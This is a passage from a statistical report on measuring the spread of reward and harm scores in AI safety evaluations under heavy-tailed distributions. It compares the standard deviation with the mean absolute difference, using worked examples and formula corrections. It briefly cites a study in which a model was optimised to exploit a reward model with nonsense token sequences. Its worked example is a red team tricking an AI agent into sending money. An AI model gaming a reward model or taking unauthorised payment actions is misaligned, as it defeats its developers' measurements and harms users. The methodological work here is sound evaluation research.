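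Later work on newer reward models mostly agrees that their tails are light. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. Their introduction cites Kwa and colleagues for heavy-tailed reward scores, but Kwa and colleagues' measurements suggest light tails. To study heavy tails, Zhang and colleagues had to create them by raising the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. If the original rewards are roughly normal, even the tenth power has a finite variance.

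Their second experiment is the main contrary evidence. They trained a small language model to exploit a fixed reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, by searching directly over token sequences, including ones that make no sense as text. With the usual KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier right tail than a normal distribution. A penalty that weighs large changes in probability more heavily reduced the effect. They did not fit a tail index, so it is unknown whether the variance was close to infinite. But a tail measured on ordinary outputs evidently does not describe the outputs of a model trained to exploit the same reward model, so the test has to be repeated on the outputs that the report covers.

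Other studies assume the shape of the reward distribution more than they test it. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats rewards as normally distributed when deciding how many responses to sample, and justifies this partly by the central limit theorem. That theorem applies to sums of many small contributions and, in its usual form, assumes that each has finite variance, so it cannot show that reward scores have finite variance. The method also replaces extremely low rewards with the current mean. This is sensible when searching for the best response, but a safety evaluator may care most about the worst. A heavy lower tail also makes the variance infinite, just as a heavy upper tail does. An evaluator can test the lower tail by reversing the sign of every score and repeating the analysis.

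A larger variance does not imply a heavier tail. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct answers had higher average rewards, but incorrect answers often had a larger variance, so they might account for most of the very highest rewards. Two normal distributions with different variances would give the same pattern.

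So reward scores on ordinary outputs probably have a finite variance, which makes σ a legitimate measure of their spread. There is most reason to suspect infinite variance when someone has optimised the outputs against the reward model.

### Losses in money and records

Harm outside the laboratory looks quite different. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) fitted a generalised Pareto tail to losses in complaints about cybercrime. The paper calls ξ the "tail index", so its figures have to be inverted:

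| Complaints | ξ | α = 1/ξ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81 | 1.24 |
| Fraud (87.3% of the data) | 0.81 | 1.23 |
| Breach of trust (4.9% of the data) | 0.85 | 1.17 |

All three values of α are between 1 and 2, so the mean and g are finite and σ is infinite. A reader who mistook 0.81 for α would wrongly conclude that the mean was infinite too. According to the paper, the breach-of-trust sample is too small to say definitively how it differs from the others.

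Some cyber losses may have even heavier tails. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) calculated Hill estimates for losses between 2008 and 2020, and for some types of event they were consistent with an infinite mean, which would make g infinite too. Its summary statistics for 719 malicious data breaches also allow a version of the largest-share check. The standard deviation is more than seven times the mean, and the kurtosis, a measure based on fourth powers, is 303. Kurtosis equals n times the sum of the squared shares, where a share is one loss's part of the sum of squares. The squared shares therefore add up to 303/719 = 0.42, so the largest share is between 0.42 and its square root, 0.65, which means that a single breach accounts for 42% to 65% of the sample variance.

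Distributions other than a power law can also explain figures like these. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) fitted several distributions to the number of records exposed in hacks since 2014. A lognormal tail and a Pareto tail with an upper limit both fitted well, and the data could not distinguish between them. Both have finite variance, whereas an ordinary Pareto tail has infinite variance if α is small enough. Whether the variance is finite depends on breaches larger than any in the data, so a better fit to the existing ones may never settle the question.

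Nobody appears to have published a fitted tail index for harm caused by AI systems, whether in money, records or casualties, and the available data don't allow one. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, but their severities are only ordinal ratings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, finds that AI use is growing much faster than the number of recorded incidents, but states that this trend does not describe the distribution of losses. Its incident index also counts near-misses together with actual harms.

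Cyber losses are the closest substitute for data on AI harm, particularly for agents that handle payments or personal data. They make it plausible that uncapped AI harm has infinite variance, but they don't show that it does. Evaluators who measure harm in dollars or records should therefore test their own data for infinite variance.

### Forecasts of agent failures

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) train models so that a small evaluation predicts their worst failures in deployment more accurately. They extrapolate from the highest risk scores by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the survival function against the score itself, whereas a power-law test would use the logarithm of the score. Their fit therefore assumes an exponential tail, and they list Pareto tails among those for which the assumption fails. They use a generalised Pareto fit only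 as a side check on the trained models, so the paper gives no estimate of α for agent failures.

In any case, the scores could not show whether uncapped harm has infinite variance, because they measure quantities with upper limits. For language models, the risk score is −log(−log p), where p is the probability of a bad output such as revealing a password. The score has no upper limit, but p cannot exceed 1. For the agent in the gridworld, a simple navigation task with traps, the score is the expected reward lost relative to the best possible route, which is limited by the task's fixed length.

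Their results show that no tail test, whether a graph or an estimator, can detect a kind of failure that is absent from the sample. In the password experiment, strong adversarial prompts made up 0.32% of the attempts. A sample of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. On real prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

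### Importance weights

The estimation method can also cause infinite variance, even when the harm is a yes-or-no outcome. To measure a rare harm, evaluators can sample from a model that produces it more often, as Angell and colleagues did. They then multiply each result by a weight w = p(x)/q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the tested model and the sampling model, respectively, produce output x, and average the products to estimate the true rate of harm. But if the sampling model almost never produces an output that the tested model produces fairly often, that output gets a very large weight when it does appear.

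Suppose outputs differ along a single dimension x, with density e^(−x) under the tested model and 3e^(−3x) under the sampling model. Both tails are thin. The weight is w = e^(2x)/3, and under the sampling model

P(w > v) = (3v)^(−1.5) for v ≥ 1/3.

The weights follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1/3, so they have a mean of 1, a g of 1.0 and an infinite σ. If the sampling density were ½e^(−x/2) instead, which has a longer tail than the tested model's, no weight could exceed 2. The sampling model should therefore give ample probability to the tested model's outputs, especially the harmful ones.

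A language model has a finite number of possible outputs of a given length, so the weights have a maximum as long as the sampling model can produce everything the tested model can. But that maximum may be too large to help in practice. If the tested model gives each of 100 tokens a probability only 1.2 times as high as the sampling model does, the weight is 1.2^100, or about 80 million.

Aki Vehtari and other statisticians devised the Pareto k diagnostic for this situation. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights and reports the estimated ξ as k, which is unrelated to the k of the Hill estimator. A value below 0.5 indicates a finite variance. Vehtari and colleagues smooth the largest weights using the fitted distribution, and they consider the resulting average usable up to a k of about 0.7, or α of about 1.4. When k is between 0.5 and 0.7, the variance is infinite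 but the mean may still be worth reporting. Evaluators average the products of weight and harm, so they should run the test on those products as well as on the weights.

The diagnostic has the same limitation as the other tests, because it can only use weights that the sample contains. Schwarzer and Niekum avoid importance sampling, which would sample harmful outputs on purpose, because causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation.

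### Why a limit on real harm does not rescue σ

All real harm is bounded. Only a finite amount of money can be lost, and *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* puts the largest possible breach at tens of billions of records. Reward scores are also bounded, because a model with a finite context window accepts only finitely many inputs, as Kwa and colleagues point out. The true σ is therefore always finite, and one could conclude that infinite variance is a mathematical curiosity.

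The premise is correct, but σ then depends mainly on where the limit is, as it does with a high cap on a severity score. The table shows this for a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, with everything above the limit removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1. It uses α = 1.5, from the running example, and α = 1.24, the value for all cyber complaints.

| Largest possible score | σ at α = 1.5 | g at α = 1.5 | σ at α = 1.24 | g at α = 1.24 |
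|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 55 | 3.0 | 243 | 6.6 |
| 10⁸ | 173 | 3.0 | 1,400 | 6.9 |
| None | infinite | 3.0 | infinite | 7.0 |

Raising the limit a hundredfold triples the standard deviation, σ, in the first case and multiplies it by almost six in the second, but it hardly changes the mean absolute difference, g.

A sample provides almost no information about which row applies. With 20,000 outputs at α = 1.5, the chance of any score above 10⁶ is about 1 in 50,000, and half of such samples contain no score above about 940. The three distributions would produce practically the same data and sample standard deviation s, although their true standard deviations are 55, 173 and infinite. Kwa and colleagues deal with the same difficulty by calling a bounded distribution "effectively heavy-tailed" if its maximum is large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to that maximum.

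A limit helps if the scores reach it. They then cluster near the top of the range, and σ can be estimated with more data, as with a severity score that has a low cap. If the limit is far beyond the largest observed loss, anyone who reports a true σ has to assume a value for the limit and should state that value beside σ.

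## Calculating the mean absolute difference and its precision under moderate tails

If the variance is finite, σ is a legitimate measure of spread, but s may still estimate it imprecisely. Comparing s with g is simplest for moderate tails, meaning here a tail index α above 4, because the fourth moment is then finite and the uncertainty of s depends on it. Heavier tails change how both estimates behave as the sample grows.

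### From pairs to sorted scores

The sample value of g is the average gap over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of scores:

g = 2/(n(n − 1)) × the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs with i < j.

With 20,000 outputs there are about 200 million pairs, but sorting makes it unnecessary to go through them. Put the scores in ascending order, so that x₍₁₎ is the smallest (the Hill estimator numbers them from the largest). The score x₍ᵢ₎ is the larger one in its pairs with the i − 1 scores before it and the smaller one in its pairs with the n − i scores after it. The total of all the gaps therefore includes x₍ᵢ₎ with a plus sign i − 1 times and with a minus sign n − i times, which leaves 2i − n − 1. Hence

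g = 2/(n(n − 1)) × the sum of (2i − n − 1)x₍ᵢ₎ over i = 1, …, n.

Once the values are sorted, the remaining computation grows linearly with n, as *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) notes for a family of measures that includes g/2.

Suppose that a red team makes 20 attempts to trick an AI agent into sending money. Twelve attempts lose nothing, and the other eight lose 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20 and 160 dollars. The weights are 2i − 21:

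| Rank i | Loss | Weight | Weight × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 0 | −19 to 3 | 0 |
| 13 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 14 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 15 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 16 | 3 | 11 | 33 |
| 17 | 5 | 13 | 65 |
| 18 | 8 | 15 | 120 |
| 19 | 20 | 17 | 340 |
| 20 | 160 | 19 | 3,040 |
| Total | 200 | | 3,628 |

So g = 2 × 3,628/(20 × 19) = 19.1. The mean is 200/20 = 10. The squared distances from 10 add up to 24,104, of which the largest loss contributes 22,500. Dividing by 19 gives 1,268.6, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, s = 35.6.

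These losses are also useful for testing software, because several plausible mistakes give a different number. The Python library SciPy has a function for L-moments, which are summaries calculated from sorted data. The second L-moment is half of g, so it would be 9.5 for these losses. In the documentation's example, the second L-moment of 100,000 draws from an exponential distribution with a true g of 1 is 0.501.

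The R package Hmisc (2024) has a function that returns g itself. Its help page, *Gini's Mean Difference*, describes g as the mean absolute difference between any two distinct elements. "Distinct" refers to positions in the list, not values, so two zeros count as a pair with a difference of zero. Leaving out tied pairs would raise g from 19.1 to 29.5.

The Hmisc function is correct, but someone translating it into another language could easily introduce an error. The code subtracts the mean from every score before applying the weights, which use i − (n − 1)/2 where the formula above has i − (n + 1)/2. Only the subtraction cancels this difference, although a comment in the code describes the subtraction as being for numerical stability only. A copy without it would give 21.2.

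The estimator in *Higher-order Gini indices* divides by n² and uses yet another slightly different set of weights. Doubling it gives 19.14 for the losses, close enough to the correct value that the error is easy to miss. But adding 100 to every loss would raise the doubled estimate by 10, even though the differences between losses stay the same. This effect disappears as n grows, and the paper proves that the estimator converges to the right value. For a small sample of reward scores, whose zero is arbitrary, the pairwise formula or its sorted equivalent is safer.

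### Why g is unbiased and s is too low on average

By definition, g is the expected gap between two independent scores. The sample g is an average of such gaps, so its expected value is also g. This is true even though the pairs overlap and so are not independent, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. It requires only that the scores have a finite mean.

The same reasoning applied to squared gaps shows that s² is an unbiased estimate of σ² when the variance is finite. Taking the square root introduces a downward bias. The variance of s is E(s²) − (E s)² = σ² − (E s)², which can't be negative, so E s is at most σ. They are equal only if s is the same in every sample.

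The bias in s is modest for moderate tails. Simulations by Gerstenberger and Vogel imply that s is on average about 6% too low with five scores from a normal distribution, and 3% too low with ten. Student's t distribution is bell-shaped with power-law tails, and its tail index equals its degrees of freedom. With 5 degrees of freedom, s is on average about 10% too low with five scores and 5% too low with ten. In the same simulations, the average sample g matched the true value apart from sampling noise.

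An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value in every sample. Suppose one output in a thousand does 1,000 units of harm and the rest do none, so that the true g is 2.0 and σ is 31.6. In 98% of samples of 20 outputs, g and s are both zero. Nearly all the other samples contain exactly one harmful output, which makes g 100 and s 224. Over many samples, g averages 2.0, but no single sample gives a value close to that. The average of s is only 4.4, about a seventh of σ.

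Because g is unbiased, a team that combines many small evaluations of the same size and kind can average their g values, and the average will approach the true g as evaluations are added. Averaging their standard deviations would not remove the bias, however many evaluations there were. To estimate the standard deviation, the team should average the s² values and then take the square root.

### How far one score can move each measure

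Removing the 160-dollar loss changes every summary of the 20 attempts:

| | All 20 attempts | Without the largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| s | 35.6 | 4.8 |
| g | 19.1 | 3.7 |

The standard deviation falls by a factor of 7.4 and g by a factor of 5.2. Pairs that include the largest loss make up 83% of the total gap and 98% of the total squared gap. So g depends less on the largest loss than s does, but neither is robust.

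Statisticians describe this sensitivity with an influence function, which gives the rate at which a measure changes when a tiny share of the distribution moves to a point x. Gerstenberger and Vogel list the functions for σ and g. With μ for the mean, and the one for g slightly rearranged, they are

for σ: ((x − μ)² − σ²)/(2σ), and for g: 2(E|x − X′| − g).

The term E|x − X′| is the average gap between x and a random score. When x is far from the centre, this gap is nearly equal to its distance from the mean, so the score's influence on g grows in proportion to that distance, while its influence on σ grows with the square of the distance. In a standard normal distribution, moving one score in a thousand to 10 raises σ by 4.8% and g by 1.6%. Moving the same scores to 100 more than triples σ and raises g by 18%.

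The squared growth applies only while the extreme scores are a small part of the total. In a sample of n where one score is M and the rest are zero, s is M/√n and g is 2M/n. Both grow in proportion to M, because the square root in s undoes the squaring once a single score dominates the sum. Multiplying the largest of the 20 losses by ten, to 1,600, raises s to 357 and g to 163. In a small sample, then, the advantage of g is only that it is a smaller multiple of the extreme score (2/n against 1/√n).

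The influence functions of s and g are both unbounded, and both measures have a breakdown point of zero. The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that, if replaced with arbitrary values, can push an estimate beyond any limit. For s and g, replacing one score is enough, and that share approaches zero as the sample grows. The median absolute deviation has a breakdown point of about one half, but its value for these losses is zero because most of them are zero. An evaluator who chose it for its robustness would therefore report no spread.

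An extreme value in a safety evaluation may be the finding itself, whereas robust statistics usually treats extreme values as contamination, such as a misplaced decimal point. If one output in a thousand becomes ten times as harmful, an evaluator may well want the reported spread to show it clearly. In that case, the mean absolute difference g has a drawback, because it responds less to the change than the standard deviation does.

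### A standard error for g

Gerstenberger and Vogel count it as an advantage of g that its variance has an exact formula for every sample size, which Z. A. Lomnicki published in 1952:

var(sample g) = [4(n − 1)σ² + 16(n − 2)J − 2(2n − 3)g²]/(n(n − 1)).

J is the average, over all draws of three independent scores X, Y and Z, of a quantity that equals (X − Y)(Z − X) when Y < X < Z and zero otherwise. The formula requires a finite σ, so the uncertainty of g depends on the second moment, although g itself doesn't.

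For large n the variance is close to 4(σ² + 4J − g²)/n. The expression in brackets is the variance, over random scores x, of E|x − X′|, the average gap that also appears in the influence function. An evaluator can therefore estimate the standard error more easily by calculating each score's average gap from all the others, taking the standard deviation of those n averages and multiplying it by 2/√n.

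Among the 20 attempts, the average gap is 10.5 for each attempt with zero loss and rises to 157.9 for the attempt with the largest loss. The standard deviation of these averages is 32.8, which gives a standard error of 14.7 for a g of 19.1. If the red team had stopped before the 160-dollar loss, it would have reported a g of 3.7 with a standard error of 1.8, and a value of 19 would have seemed impossible.

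### Relative efficiency

To compare the precision of s and g on the same scale, Gerstenberger and Vogel multiply the sample g by the true ratio σ/g, so that both estimate σ. They then divide the variance of s by the variance of the rescaled g to get the relative efficiency. For the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the large-sample variance is 3.33/n for s and 1.78/n for g, and the true values are σ = 1.29 and g = 1.38. The relative efficiency is (3.33/1.29²)/(1.78/1.38²) = 2.15, so an evaluator using s would need 2.15 times as many outputs as one using g to estimate the spread with the same relative precision.

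They calculated this limit for several symmetric distributions and then checked nine of them by simulation, drawing 100,000 samples at each of five sample sizes from 5 to 500. The table gives the relative efficiency of g for six of the nine, and values above 1 favour g. In the contaminated normal, 0.8% of scores come from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation.

| Distribution | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 500 | Large-sample limit |
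|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| t, 16 degrees of freedom | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Laplace | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| Contaminated normal | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.19 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 2.15 |

The Laplace distribution has exponential tails on both sides. The simulations did not include a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, for which the limit is 1.14. The limit stays above 1 up to 40 degrees of freedom, by which point a t distribution is very hard to tell from a normal one.

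If the scores are exactly normal, g is about 2% less efficient than s, but very little contamination removes that disadvantage. In the contaminated model, which John Tukey made popular in 1960, the two measures are equally efficient when only 0.03% of scores, or about one in 3,200, come from the wider distribution. A sample of 500 would have an 86% chance of containing none of those scores, so no evaluator could verify that the data were clean enough for s to be the better choice.

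The same paper also covers the mean absolute deviation from the median, which Tukey originally compared with s. Its efficiency is slightly higher than g's for the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, at 2.35, but only 0.88 for normal scores and 0.60 for uniform ones. The reason to prefer g to the mean absolute deviation is that g's efficiency is never far below that of the best of the three.

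The advantage of g shrinks at small sample sizes. For the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, it is 1.19 with ten scores and still below its limit with 500. The variance of s, multiplied by n, rises from 1.76 at n = 10 to 2.88 at n = 500, because much of the imprecision of s comes from rare extreme scores that small samples seldom contain. A red team with ten attempts would therefore gain little precision by using g. A benchmark with thousands of outputs and a similar tail could use g to get the same precision from about half as many outputs.

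These distributions are all symmetric, whereas harm scores tend to pile up near zero with a long tail on one side. The large-sample formulas also apply to skewed distributions, where g has a larger advantage. For an exponential distribution, the variance of s is 2/n and that of g is 4/(3n), while σ and g are equal, so the relative efficiency is 1.5. For a Pareto distribution with α = 5, it is about 6.5. In moderately sized samples it would probably be much lower than 6.5, for the same reason as with the t distribution.

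A tail index of 5 is plausible for a reward model, since Kwa and colleagues estimated about that value for Starling's highest scores on random tokens. If the scores of 100 outputs follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the large-sample standard error is about 14% of σ for the sample standard deviation and 10% of g for the sample mean absolute difference. For normal scores, both would be about 7%.

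Gerstenberger and Vogel recommend g but caution that all three measures perform poorly under heavy tails, for which much more efficient estimators of spread exist, including trimmed and quantile-based ones. Those estimators gain their precision by giving extreme scores little or no weight, which may not suit a safety report.

### Why one report's g is not comparable with another's s

Two reports on the same metric may print different measures, and a reader then needs to know how σ and g relate. Mohammed answers this through the gap between two independent scores, Y = |X − X′|. Since g is the mean of Y and σ² is half the mean of Y²,

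σ²/g² = ½(1 + c²),

where c is the standard deviation of Y divided by its mean. So σ exceeds g exactly when c is greater than 1. For an exponential distribution, the gap between two scores is itself exponential, which makes c equal to 1 and σ equal to g. A normal distribution has less variable gaps, and σ/g is 0.886.

Mohammed gives more general conditions. One uses the hazard rate, which is the density at x divided by the probability of exceeding x. If the hazard rate never rises as x increases, as with Pareto distributions, σ is at least as large as g. If the logarithm of the density is concave, as with the normal distribution, σ is at most as large as g. Some distributions meet neither condition. The table shows the possible values of σ when g is 10.

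| Distribution | σ when g = 10 |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.7 |
| Normal | 8.9 |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9.3 |
| Exponential | 10 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 14.4 |
| Pareto, α = 2.1 | 34.9 |
| Pareto, α = 2 or less (but above 1) | infinite |

A reader can't convert one measure to the other without knowing the shape of the distribution. For the 20 losses, multiplying the g of 19.1 by the normal factor of 0.886 gives 16.9, less than half of the actual s of 35.6. If one laboratory reported g and another reported s for the same data, the second would seem to have found almost twice the spread.

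For counts, which of the two measures is larger can depend on the average, even within one type of distribution. If the number of harmful actions per episode follows a Poisson distribution, Mohammed finds that σ is larger than g when the average is below about 0.67 and smaller when it is above. A safety improvement that lowered the average from 1 to 0.5 would therefore make σ larger than g, with nothing unusual happening in the tail.

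The ratio σ/g reflects the whole distribution, so it is not a reliable test for heavy tails. The t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom has power-law tails but a ratio below 1. Mohammed gives a distribution confined to the range from −1 to 1 whose ratio is above 1, with σ at 0.407 and g at 0.402. Mixing prompts of different difficulty can also raise the ratio. In another of the paper's examples, three quarters of the scores come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 and one quarter from one with a standard deviation of 2. σ is slightly larger than g overall, but smaller among scores above about 0.65.

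Mohammed therefore suggests calculating both measures from only the scores above a threshold, then raising the threshold and repeating. If the true σ of those scores is below their g, the hazard rate cannot be falling throughout that part of the tail, which rules out a Pareto tail from the threshold upwards. Mohammed leaves a formal test for future work. Until one exists, evaluators should treat the comparison as rough, particularly because s, unlike g, is too low on average. With few scores above the threshold, s could fall below g by chance even in a Pareto tail.

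The sample size also limits the ratio s/g, which can't exceed √n/2 in a sample of n scores and reaches that value when all the scores but one are equal. The sorted scores can be built up from steps, each of which adds the gap between two neighboring scores to every score above that gap. The g of the whole sample is the sum of the g values of the steps, while s is at most the sum of their s values. So s/g can't exceed the highest ratio for any single step, and a step that raises only one score has the highest, (1/√n)/(2/n) = √n/2.

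The sample ratio of standard deviation to mean absolute difference can be at most 2.24 for 20 attempts and 7.1 for 200 outputs. The 20 losses have a ratio of 1.87, close to the maximum. The lower limit is √(3n/(4(n + 1))), or 0.845 for 20 attempts, and evenly spaced scores reach it. If a report gives both measures for 20 attempts and their ratio falls outside this range, it must contain an error. A ratio inside the range is little evidence of the true σ/g, because 20 attempts cannot produce a ratio above 2.24 even when the true σ is infinite.

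## How both estimates change with sample size under a heavy tail

How quickly s and g improve with more data depends on the tail of the quantity being averaged. The estimate g averages the gaps between scores, and s² averages half the squared gaps. An average converges at the usual 1/√n rate if the averaged quantity has a tail index above 2, converges more slowly if the index is between 1 and 2, and has no finite limit if it is 1 or below. The gaps have the same tail index as the scores, α. Squaring halves it, because for a gap X, P(X² > y) = P(|X| > √y), which falls as y^(−α/2). The thresholds are therefore α = 4 and α = 2 for s, and α = 2 and α = 1 for g.

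### Four ranges of the tail index

These boundaries divide the possible values of α into four ranges. The table shows how much more data an evaluator needs in each range to halve the typical error of an estimate.

| Range | α | To halve the error of s | To halve the error of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 5 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 2 to 4 | 3 | 8 times | 4 times |
| 2 to 4 | 2.5 | 32 times | 4 times |
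| 2 to 4 | 2.1 | 2 million times | 4 times |
| 1 to 2 | 1.8 | σ is infinite | 5 times |
| 1 to 2 | 1.5 | σ is infinite | 8 times |
| 1 to 2 | 1.24 | σ is infinite | 36 times |
| 1 to 2 | 1.1 | σ is infinite | about 2,000 times |
| 1 or less | – | σ is infinite | g is infinite |

Above 4, both estimates improve at the same rate, and g only saves a constant fraction of the data.

When the tail index α is between 2 and 4, the true σ is finite but s approaches it slowly, because the error of s depends on the fourth moment, which is infinite. Horváth and Kokoszka (2008), in *Sample autocovariances of long-memory time series*, give the error of the sample variance as roughly n^(2/α − 1) in this range, compared with n^(−1/2) when the fourth moment is finite. They also show that strong dependence between distant observations can slow convergence further, which might matter for scores from one long-running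 agent. The error of the sample g still shrinks at the usual n^(−1/2) rate throughout this range, because g needs only a finite second moment to be approximately normal in large samples, as Gerstenberger and Vogel point out.

When α is just above 2, σ is finite but of little practical use. For the Pareto distribution with α = 2.1 and a minimum of 1, σ is 4.17, but the median of s is about 1.6 with 200 outputs and 2.3 with 20,000. The true g is 1.19, and an estimate from 20,000 outputs is usually within a few per cent of it.

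When the tail index α is between 1 and 2, only the sample mean absolute difference, g, approaches a finite value as the sample grows. It does so quickly near α = 2 and extremely slowly near α = 1. When α is 1 or below, the population g is infinite, as the standard deviation s is for α below 2, and the sample g tends to rise as data accumulate.

The practical gain from g is therefore largest when α is between roughly 1.5 and 3. In that range, s converges slowly or has no finite value to converge to, while g converges at close to the usual rate. Near α = 1, the advantage is mostly theoretical, because few evaluators could collect the 2,000 times more data needed to halve g's error. A sample can rarely show whether α is slightly above or slightly below 2, but the case for g is strong either way.

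The requirements are stricter if evaluators check the results repeatedly and stop when they are satisfied. *Asymptotic Anytime-Valid Inference for U-statistics* (2026) constructs confidence intervals that remain valid under this practice in large samples. Its theorem requires the data to have a finite eighth moment for the sample variance (α above 8 with a power-law tail) and a finite fourth moment for g (α above 4). The intervals could still work for somewhat heavier tails, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

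### Why s grows when the variance is infinite

Yang, Heinrich and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring productivity dispersion*, give an informal derivation of how fast s grows. It has three steps:

1. A sample of n scores is unlikely to contain one much larger than the value that a single score exceeds with probability 1/n. Setting x^(−α) = 1/n gives a typical largest score of about n^(1/α).
2. The sum of the squared scores is of the same order as the square of the largest, n^(2/α).
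3. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives s, which is of order n^(1/α − 1/2).

Yang and colleagues justify step 2 by assuming that the largest square makes up nearly all of the sum of squares. This assumption is too strong at α = 1.5, but the conclusion holds without it. The k-th largest score is typically about (n/k)^(1/α), so its square is about n^(2/α) times k^(−2/α). When α is below 2, adding k^(−2/α) over all k gives a finite total, so the sum of squares grows at the same rate as its largest term. When α is above 2, that total keeps growing with n, the sum of squares becomes proportional to n, and s levels off.

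At α = 1.5 the exponent is 1/6, so a sample 100 times larger makes s about 2.15 times larger. The same increase multiplies s by 1.13 at α = 1.9 and by 6.6 at α = 1.1.

The two laboratories' standard deviations, 4.4 from 200 outputs and 10.7 from 20,000, differ by a factor of 2.4, while the derivation gives 2.15. Most of the discrepancy arises because the derivation uses squared scores instead of squared distances from the mean. Adding the squared means (2.8² and 3.0²) to the two variances and taking square roots gives 5.2 and 11.1, a ratio of 2.13.

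The growth of the standard deviation s with sample size can hide a real improvement. Suppose a developer halves the harm of every output from a model whose severity scores have α = 1.5, then tests the new version on 64 times as many prompts. The larger sample doubles s, since 64^(1/6) = 2, so the two reports show about the same standard deviation. If two models were equally harmful, the one tested on more prompts would usually appear more erratic.

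Using equal sample sizes removes this trend but not the scatter between samples. With α = 1.5, about one in ten samples of 200 scores contains a score above 154, which is enough to raise s to about 10.7, the larger laboratory's figure. About one in twenty samples of 20,000 scores contains a score above 5,300, which raises s to at least 38.

Yang and colleagues observed both effects in real data. They pooled about 4 million measurements of labour productivity from firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, drew 20,000 subsamples of each size and calculated s for each. The average s rose with subsample size, in line with the formula at their estimated α of 1.3. Among subsamples of the same size, the 5th and 95th percentiles of s differed by about a factor of ten. The derivation uses only the tail, so a safety metric with the same α should behave similarly, even though these data come from firms.

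An evaluator with a large dataset can repeat this exercise by drawing random subsamples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 outputs and averaging s at each size. A rising average doesn't prove that the variance is infinite, because s also rises with sample size when σ is finite but s approaches it slowly, as in the example with α = 2.1. Subsampling is more useful for comparing reports. The larger laboratory could draw many subsamples of 200 from its 20,000 scores and compare their median s with the smaller laboratory's 4.4.

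### How fast the sample g approaches its true value

The gap between two scores is their sum minus twice the smaller one. Taking averages gives

g = 2(μ − m),

where μ is the mean score and m is the average of the smaller of two independent scores. The smaller score exceeds x only if both do, so its tail index is 2α, which is above 2 whenever α is above 1. The sample value of m therefore converges at the usual rate, and if only the upper tail is heavy, nearly all the error in the sample g is twice the error in the sample mean. When α is between 1 and 2, the most extreme scores are of order n^(1/α), and dividing by n gives an error of order n^(1/α − 1), or n^(−(1 − 1/α)).

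Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo, in *Gini estimation under infinite variance*, prove this rate and show that in large samples the error follows a right-skewed stable distribution with the same tail index as the scores. Stable distributions replace the normal distribution as the limit for sums of scores with infinite variance. Halving the error takes 2^(α/(α − 1)) times the data, which is 8 times at α = 1.5 and about 2,000 times at α = 1.1, compared with 4 times for a light tail.

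Their theorem assumes that scores lie above some positive minimum. Adding a constant to every score leaves g unchanged, so the minimum need not be positive, but the theorem does not cover reward scores that also have a heavy lower tail. The right skew should remain in that case, since an extreme score at either end widens the gaps between scores. *On the asymptotic distribution of the mean absolute deviation about the mean* proves the corresponding result for that measure with heavy tails on both sides, so its estimate also converges slowly.

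The theorem concerns θ = g/2, although its text calls the estimated quantity the "Gini mean deviation". Halving affects the size of the error but not the rate. The formula for θ also needs checking before anyone copies it into code. The correct weight for the i-th smallest score is

2(i − 1)/(n − 1) − 1,

which the journal version prints and which agrees with the sorted formula for g. In one equation, the 2017 preprint has 2((i − 1)/(n − 1) − 1) instead. With that misplaced bracket, the largest score has a weight of zero and every other weight is negative. Applied to the red team's 20 losses, it gives a θ of −0.45 instead of 9.5.

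The right skew makes a typical sample g too low. The sample g is still unbiased, because a few samples contain an enormous score and overestimate g by enough to offset the underestimates. The stable limit implies that the share of samples in which g is too low approaches 1/α as sample size grows, which is about 67% at α = 1.5 and 91% at α = 1.1.

The size of the shortfall depends heavily on α. These are approximate medians for the Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, calculated from the stable limit:

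| α | Outputs | Median sample g | True g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 200 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 20,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1.1 | 1,000 | 8 | 18.3 |
| 1.1 | 10 million | 14 | 18.3 |

If the two laboratories had reported g, their values would typically have been 2.5 and 2.9, which roughly agree. At α = 1.1, g is usually about a quarter too low even with 10 million outputs.

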